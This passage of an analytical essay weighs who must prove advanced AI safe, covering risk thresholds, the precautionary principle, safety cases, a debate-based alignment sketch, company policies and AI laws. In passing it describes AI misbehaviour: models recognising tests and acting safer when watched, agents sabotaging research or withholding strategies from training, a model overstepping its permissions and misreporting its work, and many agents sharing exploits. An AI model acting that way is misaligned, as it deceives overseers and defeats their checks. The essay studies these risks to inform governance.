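She also has to measure the gain and the loss on the same scale, which is hard when one is a cure for cancer and the other is extinction. Someone who counts all the people who would have lived in future centuries will get a far larger *L*, and therefore a far lower limit, than someone who counts only people alive today. So two officials who agree on everything about the system could still disagree about whether its developer has given enough evidence.

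### Releasing now or later

A developer can usually delay a system instead of giving it up for good. Suppose *B* is 1 and *L* is 99, so the limit is 1 percent. The system has a 0.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if the developer releases it now. More safety work would lower that chance to 0.2 percent, but the delay would reduce the gain by 10 percent.

- Release now: 0.995 × 1 − 0.005 × 99 = 0.50
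- Release later: 0.998 × 0.9 − 0.002 × 99 = 0.70

Waiting is better, even though the risk is already under the limit. So showing that releasing a system is better than never releasing it doesn't show that the developer should release it today. But if the delay reduces the gain by 40 percent, waiting is worth only 0.40 and the developer should release now. Waiting and releasing now are equally good if the delay reduces the gain by about 30 percent. People who ask for a delay should therefore give some account of how much safer it would make the system, and people who oppose it should give some account of how much of the gain would be lost.

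Waiting is worth more if people can learn something and change their minds. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when a choice is irreversible and its results are uncertain, keeping other options open until more is known has extra value. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* illustrates this with a rainforest, which people could use in many ways until somebody cuts it down.

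This extra value can be large, even with the same numbers. The 0.5 percent could be an average, with a 90 percent chance that the system is harmless and a 10 percent chance that it has a fault that gives it a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the delay reveals which it is, the developer can release a harmless system and scrap a faulty one. Even if the delay reduces the gain by 40 percent, waiting is now worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, which is more than 0.50. This assumes that the safety work would certainly find the fault. It also ignores anything irreversible that happens during the delay, such as the deaths of patients whom the system would have helped to cure.

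### The precautionary principle

Many environmental treaties and laws deal with uncertain threats through some form of the precautionary principle. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, contains a mild form. It says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. It doesn't put the burden of proof on anyone in particular.

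A stronger form came from a January 1998 meeting at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, where 32 scientists, activists, treaty negotiators and others agreed on a statement. They wrote that when an activity threatens health or the environment, people should take precautions even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect, and that "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public" should bear the burden of proof. According to the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), participants objected that existing policies gave new products the benefit of the doubt. If a product later did harm, its victims had the difficult task of proving that it was responsible.

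Critics have complained that this would stop all progress, because nobody can prove with certainty that anything is safe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a misconception. Opponents previously had to show harm up to some threshold, and the principle instead requires the proponent to show safety up to some threshold. But the Wingspread statement doesn't set that threshold, so an official applying it to AI would have to get one from elsewhere, such as the calculation above.

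The philosophers Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, find a similar gap: the principle leaves unclear how much evidence is needed before an activity counts as a threat. If the slightest indication is enough, every risky activity counts. If the principle requires strong evidence, it no longer applies to the uncertain cases it was meant for.

They also point out that "precautionary measures" could mean not doing the activity, making harm less likely, limiting the harm, or repairing it afterwards. An AI developer could decide not to train a system, test it more thoroughly, restrict who may use it, or set money aside for compensation. Nobody could repair extinction, so compensation is not a precaution against it.

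### When the restriction is dangerous too

The philosopher Neil Manson objected to an extreme version, which he called the catastrophe principle, under which people should take precautions against any activity that could possibly cause a catastrophe. As Turner and Hartzell explain, Manson compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because they might otherwise lose eternal happiness. But for all anyone knows, God punishes people who believe for that reason and rewards those who follow the evidence. Similarly, any precaution could itself cause a catastrophe. A worldwide ban on advanced AI, for instance, might lead to a war between nuclear powers if one tried to enforce it, so the catastrophe principle would forbid both the AI and the ban.

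This is close to Hansson's test of alternative effects, and it works against arguments that rely on possibility alone. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2003) extends the objection to any version of the principle strong enough to demand regulation without evidence that significant harm is likely. He rejects such a principle because it "leads in no direction at all", since doing nothing, regulating strictly and everything in between are all risky.

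Sunstein thinks people overlook this for psychological reasons. They dislike losses more than they like gains of the same size, and believe nature is kinder than it is. They notice dangers that come easily to mind, neglect probabilities, and forget that regulation has side effects. Someone who can vividly imagine a hostile AI may never think of the patients who would die waiting for a drug that AI could have discovered. But Sunstein doesn't require proof of harm before governments act. He accepts that even a low risk can justify regulation, and that it makes sense to spend a lot to prevent an unlikely disaster, such as a terrorist attack.

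The calculation of the limit can take account of dangerous restrictions. It assumed that never releasing the system changes nothing. If there is instead a probability *r* of an equally bad catastrophe without the system, release is better when

*p* < (*B* + *r* × *L*) ÷ (*B* + *L*).

With *B* at 1, *L* at 99 and *r* at 0.5 percent, the limit rises from 1 percent to about 1.5 percent. So the official can still decide when there are risks on both sides, as long as she can compare them.

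#### Versions that avoid the objection

Several philosophers have tried to repair the principle for cases where nobody can supply such figures. Daniel Steel requires that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution not also forbid that precaution. If the mere possibility of catastrophe rules out both advanced AI and a ban on it, people should demand better evidence of danger until the principle rules out only one of them. Boyer-Kassem, in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent*, discusses a version that requires a scientifically plausible mechanism by which the activity could cause catastrophe. Someone who invokes this version against AI would have to explain how training could produce harmful goals and how a system could then act on them. The Hugging Face incident gives some support to the first part of that explanation.

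Stephen Gardiner starts from the maximin rule, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule is far too cautious if used everywhere. If one option yields either 7 or 6 and another yields either 15 or 5, it selects the first, giving up a chance of 15 to guarantee at least 6 rather than 5. Gardiner therefore uses it only when the threats are realistic and people have little or no idea of the probabilities, care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and find the worst outcomes of the other options unacceptable.

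Extinction is clearly unacceptable, and many people would say that nobody knows its probability. The two sides disagree about whether it is a realistic threat. The condition about gains is also a problem, because a person with a disease that only advanced AI is likely to cure cares a great deal about the gains that would be lost through caution.

Steel also offers a historical argument for precaution. He finds that governments have repeatedly responded too late to emerging threats, often leading to serious and lasting harm. In supposed cases of excessive precaution, he often found no regulation, or only mild measures that were easy to reverse, such as a warning label on American products containing the sweetener saccharin. He argues that governments act late because delay often benefits an influential party now, while the harm is uncertain or far away. That description fits AI companies fairly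 well. But a long ban on advanced AI would be far more burdensome than a warning label, so the history supports moderate precautions better than extreme ones.

### Pascal's mugging

As *L* grows, the limit on acceptable risk falls towards zero, which can make the probability of a big enough catastrophe seem irrelevant. Martin Peterson has formulated a version of the precautionary principle that rules out any option with a non-zero probability of a sufficiently terrible outcome. Applied to AI, it would rule out building advanced systems and probably every alternative.

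A thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging shows what is wrong with letting the size of a loss decide everything. A stranger with no weapon asks you for £10. If you refuse, he says, he will use magic powers to kill 10<sup>15</sup> people in another universe. You think there is only a one in a trillion chance that he is telling the truth. The expected number of deaths if you refuse is

10<sup>15</sup> × 10<sup>−12</sup> = 1,000,

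and it would surely be worth £10 to save 1,000 people. If you protest that one in a trillion is too generous, he can simply name a larger number.

Most people think you should keep your money, though philosophers disagree about why. Manson's reason is that a different stranger might kill just as many people if you do pay. Another reason is that nobody can reliably tell a probability of one in a trillion from one in a thousand trillion, but the expected deaths are 1,000 in the first case and one in the second. A person who acts on such calculations also gives everyone else a reason to invent enormous threats.

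If a company treated all probabilities below some cutoff as zero, it could ignore the danger from each of its releases, even when the releases together carried a substantial risk.

Some arguments for caution openly rely on Pascal's reasoning. In *A Prudential Argument for Precaution under Uncertainty and High Risk*, Haller considers models that predict a global catastrophe if certain human activities continue. He argues that people have self-interested reasons to take precautions even if the models don't convince them. This argument is sensible if the models have a reasonable chance of being right, but it becomes a case of Pascal's mugging if the chance is tiny and only the size of the catastrophe makes it matter.

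Someone who says that extinction would be so bad that its likelihood doesn't matter can fairly be accused of Pascal's mugging. Critics sometimes make that charge against all worries about AI, but it is unfair to someone like Häggström, who puts the risk over the next century at about 10 percent. People insure their houses against much less likely disasters. Häggström still has to give reasons for his figure, because anyone can claim that a risk is 10 percent as easily as the stranger can claim to have magic powers.

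### The safe uncertainty fallacy

The blogger Scott Alexander describes an opposite mistake in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He uses the term "safe uncertainty fallacy" for concluding that everything will be fine because nobody has any idea what will happen. If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth, nobody would know what to expect, but that would not be a reason to relax.

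Alexander was criticising *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), an essay by the economist Tyler Cowen on Marginal Revolution. Cowen argues that nobody is good at predicting the long-term results of radical new technologies. Nobody foresaw that the printing press would help bring about both the scientific revolution and wars of religion. He recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, and considers every specific scenario unlikely, including extinction. He also thinks arguing about the future tends to make people too pessimistic, because it is easier to describe how everything could be destroyed than how it would hold together. He supports work on alignment and has funded some of it.

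Alexander considers three ways to get from this agnosticism to a low estimate of the risk. Cowen might mean, for example, that inventions have almost never threatened to wipe out humanity, so AI probably won't. Alexander answers that one could just as well count the times a more intelligent human species replaced a less intelligent one. That history is doubtful, because a species can also gradually evolve into its successor, but he is right that choosing one comparison over another requires an argument.

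Or Cowen might mean that extinction is only one of a hundred possibilities. This is the counting argument again, used this time to support optimism, and it fails for the same reason, which is that a list of possibilities doesn't show how likely each one is. Last, he might mean that we should treat the chance of extinction as zero until someone proves otherwise. Alexander compares this to early in the coronavirus pandemic, when some doctors said there was no evidence that the virus could spread between people and took this as a reason not to worry, even though they also had no evidence that it couldn't.

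There is also a problem with Alexander's own rule that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 percent. The starship can't have a 50 percent chance each of destroying us, ignoring us and trading with us. Alexander does not rely on this rule for AI. He says he has thought about that question a lot, and he puts the chance of extinction at 33 percent.

#### What uncertainty does to the estimate

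A reader commenting on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI* observes that radical uncertainty should make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic. When the loss is much bigger than the gain, the effect on optimists matters more. Someone who was sure the risk was 0.01 percent might come to think it is equally likely to be 0.01 percent or 1 percent. Her estimate would then be the average, about 0.5 percent. If the highest acceptable risk is 0.1 percent, becoming less certain would lead her to oppose a release she had supported.

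But Alexander's three readings leave out Cowen's best argument. Cowen imagines someone asking whether he would board a plane if he had no idea whether it could land safely. He replies that staying on the ground isn't an option. He says Americans have had decades of relative safety and little radical technological change, but he expects this to end soon with or without AI. He argues that AI would at least bring great benefits and might help with other threats to humanity's existence.

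In terms of the calculation, Cowen is saying that *r*, the probability of catastrophe without AI, is well above zero. This is a legitimate reason to accept a higher *p*. But it can justify a release only if *p* is not much greater than *r*, and a radical agnostic has little basis for saying so. The upheavals Cowen expects without AI would also have to be about as bad as extinction, or they would raise the limit on *p* by much less.

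*My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023) shares a description of an interview in which Cowen argues that people who expect AI to destroy mankind need to make a more convincing case. They do have this debater's burden. The introduction to a reprint of Cowen's essay *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, who thought that developers shouldn't scale up their systems further "until they have understood whether they can control it". Hinton was putting a decision burden on developers, and that burden could apply even if Cowen had never heard a convincing argument for doom.

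### Reasons to put the burden on developers

Developers could also owe evidence even if catastrophe is unlikely, because they create the risk and impose it on people who have not agreed to it. A mountaineer doesn't have to justify taking a one in a hundred chance of dying, but she may not impose that chance on a stranger. The harm principle in political philosophy is roughly that governments may restrict people's freedom only to prevent harm to others. Its defenders usually require the harm to be fairly probable. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some writers extend the principle to harms of unknown probability if they are scientifically plausible and severe enough.

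Developers also collect much of the profit while bearing little of the loss. Let the gain to everyone be 1 and the loss to everyone be 99, so that the limit is 1 percent. If the company receives 0.2 of the gain and can lose at most 1, because it can't lose more than it owns, its own limit is

0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 1) = 0.17, or 17 percent.

A company that considered only its own interests would release a system with a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, which is ten times the limit when everyone's interests are counted. Its owners would also die if humanity did, but their lives are a tiny part of the total loss. This is a reason not to let the company judge whether its evidence is good enough, even if its staff are honest.

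Developers also hold most of the evidence and can decide whether to produce more. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri argues that companies have an incentive to gather information if they must show that a product is safe, but may deliberately avoid gathering it if the product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise. For example, a £1 million test might have a 5 percent chance of finding a fault that would cancel a £1 billion release. If the company may release without testing, running the test costs it £51 million on average, counting the chance of cancellation. If it can't release without the test, the test is clearly worth paying for.

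The developer can have the duty to produce the evidence, while people with no stake in the release check it. This helps because the developer, like a used car seller, knows the most about the product but has a motive to hide its faults. Arcuri also describes dividing the burden between opponents and proponents, much as courts do when a defendant pleads self-defence. Opponents would provide some evidence of serious or irreversible harm, and proponents would provide information to get approval. Without the requirement on opponents, inventors would have to rule out catastrophe even for products that nobody has reason to think could cause one.

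### Lost benefits, rivals and proving a negative

A demand for evidence can lead to deaths if it delays a useful system. The political philosopher Stephen John has argued that governments have a stronger duty not to harm people than to benefit them, so harm from wrongly permitting something counts for more than an equal benefit lost by refusing it. On this view, *L* should be larger relative to *B*. But for a patient, dying because a regulator kept a good treatment off the market may be about as bad as dying from a harmful treatment it approved. Even if John is right, lost benefits still count for something, and the calculation about waiting shows that they can be large enough to make a delay a mistake.

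Cowen also doubts that countries could agree to slow down, and fears that if America waits, it will have to deal with systems built in China. Suppose a careful developer's system has a 1.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the developer holds back, a rival beyond the reach of any regulator will release a system with a 3 percent chance. If a safe release brings a gain of 1 and a catastrophe a loss of 99, the careful developer's release has an expected value of −0.5 and the rival's has an expected value of −2. It would be best if neither released anything, but the careful developer's release is better than the rival's.

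This argument holds only if the careful release replaces the rival's. If both are released and their risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 4.5 percent. The rival must also be close behind, since a developer with a two-year lead can delay for one year and still release first. The rival can also make the same argument about the careful developer. A developer who appeals to competition therefore must provide evidence about its competitors as well as its own system.

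Developers are right that they can't prove a system will never cause a catastrophe, but regulators often accept less than certainty. Toxicologists, for example, take a dose that was acceptable in animal experiments, usually divide it by 100, and treat the result as acceptable for people. They can do this because they can measure doses and know roughly how animals compare with humans. Nobody has an equivalent number to divide by when the danger is a system's goals.

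If the limit were 0.1 percent, testing alone could not easily show that a system met it. A system with a one in a thousand chance of failing each trial could easily pass hundreds in a row, and one that could tell it was being tested might pass them all. The developer still has the burden of proof, because the difficulty of showing safety doesn't make the people at risk any safer. But an official who demands evidence that no available method could produce has in effect banned the system, and she should be prepared to defend her demand as a ban.

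## What developers would have to show and what rules require

No developer could prove that its system cannot have a harmful goal. A system with a harmful goal could show any good behaviour the developer records, for instance because the goal gives it no reason to do damage until next year. Looking inside the system wouldn't provide that proof either, because researchers' method of reading goals from billions of numbers could be wrong.

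More testing can lower an estimate of the risk, but never to zero. Suppose a system has the same small chance of doing something harmful in every trial, and the trials are independent. A developer that runs *n* trials and sees no harm can be 95 percent confident that the chance is below roughly 3 ÷ *n*. So 3,000 clean trials would support a limit of 0.1 percent per trial, and 3 million would support a limit of one in a million. These limits are too low if the system behaves more safely when it recognises a test.

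Dario Amodei of Anthropic accepts in an essay of 30 November 2026 that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero", though he writes that the right choices can make them very small. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes this and complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei does owe an argument, because a risk that can't be reduced to zero could still be 0.01 percent or 20 percent.

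### Claims that evidence could support

A developer can instead try to show that the risk is below a stated limit. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives 0.1 percent as an example limit on the chance of catastrophe, and recommends lower limits for worse catastrophes. The limit applies to a "deployment window", a fixed period after which the developer must make its case again. The length of that period matters because even a small yearly risk adds up.

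The limit on risk should depend on what people stand to lose, so evidence about a system can't determine it. A developer that sets its own limit can make its burden of proof as light as it likes. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, found that the numerical thresholds in companies' safety policies lacked rigorous justification.

A safety claim should also be about one system in one setting. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on a task for a long time. When the company's staff began using it, it failed in ways that the pre-deployment tests had not captured, so OpenAI suspended access and wrote new tests. Evidence that a model is safe when it answers short questions may be weak evidence that it is safe when left to work for days.

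Finally, the developer has to answer each specific reason for doubt. "It might be pretending" is too general, because it applies equally to every system that has ever behaved well, and no developer can answer every such story. "Its training rewarded it for getting round impossible tasks" is about this system, and the developer can reply by showing that it repaired the tasks, retrained the system and looked for the behaviour again. A general doubt can become specific as people learn more. Researchers have shown that models often recognise tests, so the suspicion that a system is pretending now deserves a better answer.

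### The parts of a safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Six British industries used safety cases before anyone proposed them for AI. The developer writes the case, and an evaluator, such as a regulator or an industry committee, decides whether it is good enough. If it isn't, the system is not deployed, even if nobody has shown that it is dangerous.

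Clymer and colleagues ask developers to begin their case by describing the setting they want to deploy in and everything they want to deploy, including the models, other software and people involved. Because the claim "this won't cause a catastrophe" is too vague to check, the developer replaces it with a list of specific outcomes that must not happen, such as the system helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction. The developer must also justify its assumptions about the setting, for example that customers will follow the terms of service.

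The developer then divides the whole system into parts and argues that no part is likely to cause any of the listed outcomes by itself, and that the parts are also unlikely to cause them in combination. This last step is easy to neglect. In the Hugging Face incident, a single agent might have achieved little, but hundreds of agents shared what they found.

Clymer and colleagues describe several kinds of argument, some of which don't depend on the system's goals. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. To support this, testers list plans by which the system or its users might cause one, and design easier tasks that anyone carrying out those plans would have to be able to do. The developer then trains the system to do the easier tasks as well as it can. If it still fails, that is evidence that it couldn't carry out the plans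 either. The developer must also argue that the testers are nearly as good at inventing plans as the people and systems that might try to cause a catastrophe.

Inability arguments stop working once systems become capable enough. Developers may then rely on restrictions around the system, or make a trustworthiness argument, which says that the system could do great harm but won't, because it reliably behaves as they intended. The system's goals matter to this second argument. Good behaviour in tests supports it only if that behaviour will continue in use, and Clymer and colleagues give two reasons why it might not. Conditions may change, for example because millions of customers try harder than the testers did to make the system misbehave. Some inputs may also be too rare for any tester to come across, but common enough that some customer will.

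One way to fill this gap is to argue that the system would cause a catastrophe only if it were deliberately waiting for an opportunity, and that it isn't. Clymer and colleagues think such arguments will probably need fundamental research advances. They also consider relying on advice from other AI systems that people trust, though developers would first have to argue that those systems are trustworthy. They rated each of their example arguments on how soon developers could use it, how much confidence it could give, and whether it would work for very powerful systems, and none got full marks on all three.

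Clymer and colleagues recommend that evaluators read a "risk case", which sets out objections, alongside the developer's safety case. This would in effect put the system "on trial". The comparison is slightly misleading, since the developer still needs a good case even if every objection fails. They also want auditors to keep checking after release and to revoke permission if new evidence undermines the safety case.

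What is left is the remaining risk. In an invented example, a developer lists three outcomes that must not happen and shows that each has at most a 0.03 percent chance. The total is at most 0.09 percent, which is under a limit of 0.1 percent. But suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, and that the risk would then be 10 percent. Her estimate is

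0.99 × 0.0009 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0019, or 0.19 percent.

This is nearly twice the limit, and more than half of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. When the limit is very low, the evaluator may learn more by checking the reasoning for mistakes than by asking for a more precise estimate.

### An example based on debate

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) sketch how a developer could argue that a particular system's goals are not misaligned. They treat misalignment as a real possibility but don't take a position on how likely it is in general. In their example, an AI company uses an agent slightly better than its human staff for AI research, and the danger is that the agent sabotages the research, perhaps by inventing results.

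Each task would take a person between 5 and 15 days, so nobody can check all the work. Buhl and colleagues therefore propose training the agent through debates between two AI systems. One gives an answer and breaks the argument for it into smaller claims. The other assigns each claim a probability. The debate then breaks a disputed claim into smaller and smaller pieces until a human judge can settle one, and training rewards the systems according to the result.

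Suppose the agent reports that a new training method reduces errors by a tenth. That result depends on several smaller claims, including that the test questions did not appear in the training data. If its opponent disputes that claim, the judge may need to check only one file. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than the truth under this kind of questioning, so the systems do best by being honest.

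The developer would have to defend four claims:

- Training has continued until both systems play the debate game about as well as anyone could.
- Systems that play that well give wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
- Further training during use keeps the fraction small.
- The setting is one where that many errors cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The last claim limits what the case can justify. A company can use an agent that is wrong once in every thousand answers to suggest experiments, but not to make decisions that could each kill millions of people. Buhl and colleagues express this with two quantities: ρ, the largest loss a single decision can cause, and *k*, the delay before the developer can retrain the system. If each decision can cost at most £1,000 and the agent makes 200 decisions before retraining, at most £200,000 is at stake in that period. Given a perfect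 training objective, the total loss compared with an aligned system would grow in proportion to ρ*k*√*T*, where *T* is the number of steps, so a hundred times as many steps would raise it only tenfold. These limits on the loss do not help if a single decision could cause human extinction, because ρ would then be the value of human survival.

#### What nobody has shown yet

The first claim assumes that the agent tries every strategy that would win debates. But the agent might avoid some of them on purpose, so that training never rewards them. For example, it might never use a certain kind of counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Buhl and colleagues want a guarantee that this isn't happening, but say they do not yet know how to get one. One of their ideas is to train a second model to predict how much reward the agent is passing up.

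The second claim assumes that the debaters can find the flaws in each other's arguments. But an argument can contain a mistake that neither side has the computing power to find, and in earlier versions of debate, a dishonest system could use such arguments to avoid losing. Buhl and colleagues believe that a newer version solves this. It works only if small changes in the debaters' starting probabilities don't greatly change the result. When that assumption fails, the system gives no answer, which is safe but not very useful if it happens often.

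The case also assumes that human judges usually reward correct answers to the questions that reach them. Buhl and colleagues restrict the agent to questions about AI research that don't call for value judgements, partly because they expect people to be less biased about those. In experiments, debate has helped judges reach the right answer when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but so far not when both had much the same information. In theory, debaters with unlimited computing power could guide a judge to the right answer on extremely hard problems, but real systems have limited computing power.

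Buhl and colleagues conclude that their sketch cannot yet support a strong argument for alignment, though they hope better techniques will change this. They suggest combining the sketch with independent arguments, such as evidence from a system's behaviour or its inner workings. A company that relied on the sketch alone today would not meet a decision burden, but it would know which evidence was missing.

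### What companies have promised

Developers' first detailed promises depended on what a model could do, not on anyone's view of AI goals. Under the commitments described in Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), if a model has a certain ability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, and must delay the model if the safeguards aren't ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must make sure that consumers can't easily get it to do so. People can agree on such a rule while disagreeing about how soon the danger will arrive. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the policies it compared all set conditions for halting development and deployment.

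Ability is a sensible trigger because developers can measure it more easily than goals. But a rule based on ability must also address goals once a system is capable enough to do harm by itself. Anthropic's earlier policy had such a rule. *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* quotes a commitment to develop an "affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. This is close to promising a safety case, but the commitment doesn't define "acceptable".

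In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this policy with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor reported that the new version dropped the pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI's policy similarly allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under these clauses, the evidence a developer must provide depends on what its rivals do. A rival's recklessness can be a reason to go ahead, as the earlier comparison of a careful and a careless developer showed, but it doesn't show whether the developer's own system is safe.

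In August, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said it would delay its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it gathered "more evidence of alignment before proceeding", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It started the run ten days later. In September, OpenAI promised to slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard if continuing would pose an unacceptable risk. Read literally, this promise lets work continue until someone finds that the risk is unacceptable.

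OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, reverses that. It says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star". It admits that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment inside or outside the company.

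According to the Chinese report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, the guidelines have someone from another team look for flaws in the training team's case and write a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. If a new problem undermines the case, the company must be ready to pause every run that relies on it. Having to persuade every one of these leaders puts a heavy burden on the training team, but they all work for the company that wants to train the model.

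By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance from research to internal use and then to customers. It gave the example of GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company held back because the model had overstepped its permissions in tests. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was also held back because it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done.

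Twelve days later OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes that progress beyond each of a series of capability thresholds "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". This almost explicitly puts a decision burden on developers. OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which is roughly how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure means a more capable model. The test for passing the first threshold would focus on whether people can follow what a model is doing. The statement sets no limit on the remaining risk, and OpenAI accepts that applying the standards will take some judgement. OpenAI also asks for limits on how much smarter than people even a perfectly aligned superintelligence may become, so evidence about the system's goals would not be enough by itself to lift those limits.

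OpenAI takes a similar position on AI systems that improve themselves without human involvement. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company as saying that nobody should pursue this "unless and until it can be done safely", and that common standards could define what counts as high-quality evidence. Without such standards, two companies could both promise to demonstrate safety but mean very different things.

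Outsiders can check some of this evidence, but companies still decide how much. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" but told its employees not to share some categories of information, including its models' designs. METR also took part in a trial inside OpenAI, and said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. A company may have good commercial reasons to keep its designs secret, but if an evaluator needs the secret information to judge whether the case is sound, the evaluator has to treat that part of the case as unsupported.

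### Documents, audits and permission

A law can require developers to document risks without requiring them to prove safety. Suppose a company honestly estimates a 5 percent chance that its new system will cause a catastrophe. If the law only requires it to publish that estimate, it can release the system the same day. If the law requires an audit, an independent auditor may confirm that 5 percent is a reasonable estimate, but whether that stops the release depends on what the auditor or the government can do next. Only a law that requires permission puts the whole decision burden on the company, because the company must persuade an official that 5 percent is low enough before it can release the system.

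The European Union's AI Act mostly requires developers to document and reduce risks. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents. They do not need a licence. The European Commission can demand information, impose fines, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

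The Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so falls under these duties, if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. A developer can argue that its model is an exception and does not pose systemic risks, but the Commission will reject arguments that are not well enough supported. The developer therefore carries the burden of proof on whether the duties apply. A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act comes closer to requiring a safety case. Signatories set criteria for acceptable risk, report to the authorities on each model, and promise not to proceed if the risk does not meet those criteria.

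California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act is about disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, and report serious incidents. They may not make false or misleading statements about those risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety protocols and report incidents. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices meet the European and Californian rules. The framework applies mainly to models the company has released, and only in some cases to those it uses internally. The Hugging Face agents were mostly copies of a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

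The federal government has relied on voluntary measures. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* mentions a June 2026 executive order that set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord at the White House that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The Associated Press called it an accord to "self-police". A bad report from an auditor could embarrass a company that signed, but the accord gives nobody the legal power to stop a release.

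Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want much stricter rules. Their bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause the development of other advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Developers would then need federal approval before deploying those other systems. The newspaper gave the bill little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress.

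An October 2025 public statement organised by the Future of Life Institute also calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it.

| Rule | Who must bring evidence | Of what | To what standard | If the evidence fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developer | Systemic risks and the steps taken against them | Adequate assessment and reduction, with no numerical limit | Fines; the Commission can restrict or withdraw the model |
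| California's Act | Large developer | Its framework, risk assessments and incidents | Truthful, and consistent with its own framework | Civil penalties |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Large developer | Its safety protocols and incidents | Publication and prompt reporting | Civil penalties |
| White House accord | Companies that signed | Their internal controls | Review by an external auditor | No legal penalty |
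| Sanders-Casar bill, advanced AI | Developer | That the system meets federal rules | For the new department to decide | No deployment |
| Sanders-Casar bill, superintelligence | Nobody | Nothing | No evidence would be enough | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution of the company |
| October 2025 statement | Whoever wants the prohibition lifted | Safety, control and public support | Broad scientific consensus and strong public support | The proposed prohibition would continue |

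The rules already in force mainly require developers to document what they do and answer for it later. For most releases, developers therefore don't have to prove that their systems are safe, although they now publish a good deal about safety.

#### Amodei's middle course

Amodei's essay proposes a law between these extremes, and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026) sets out his principles. Companies would have to assess risks when they start training a new frontier model, when they begin using it themselves, and when they release it. Government bodies or approved outsiders would test and audit the models, and independent evaluators would have nearly as much access as employees.

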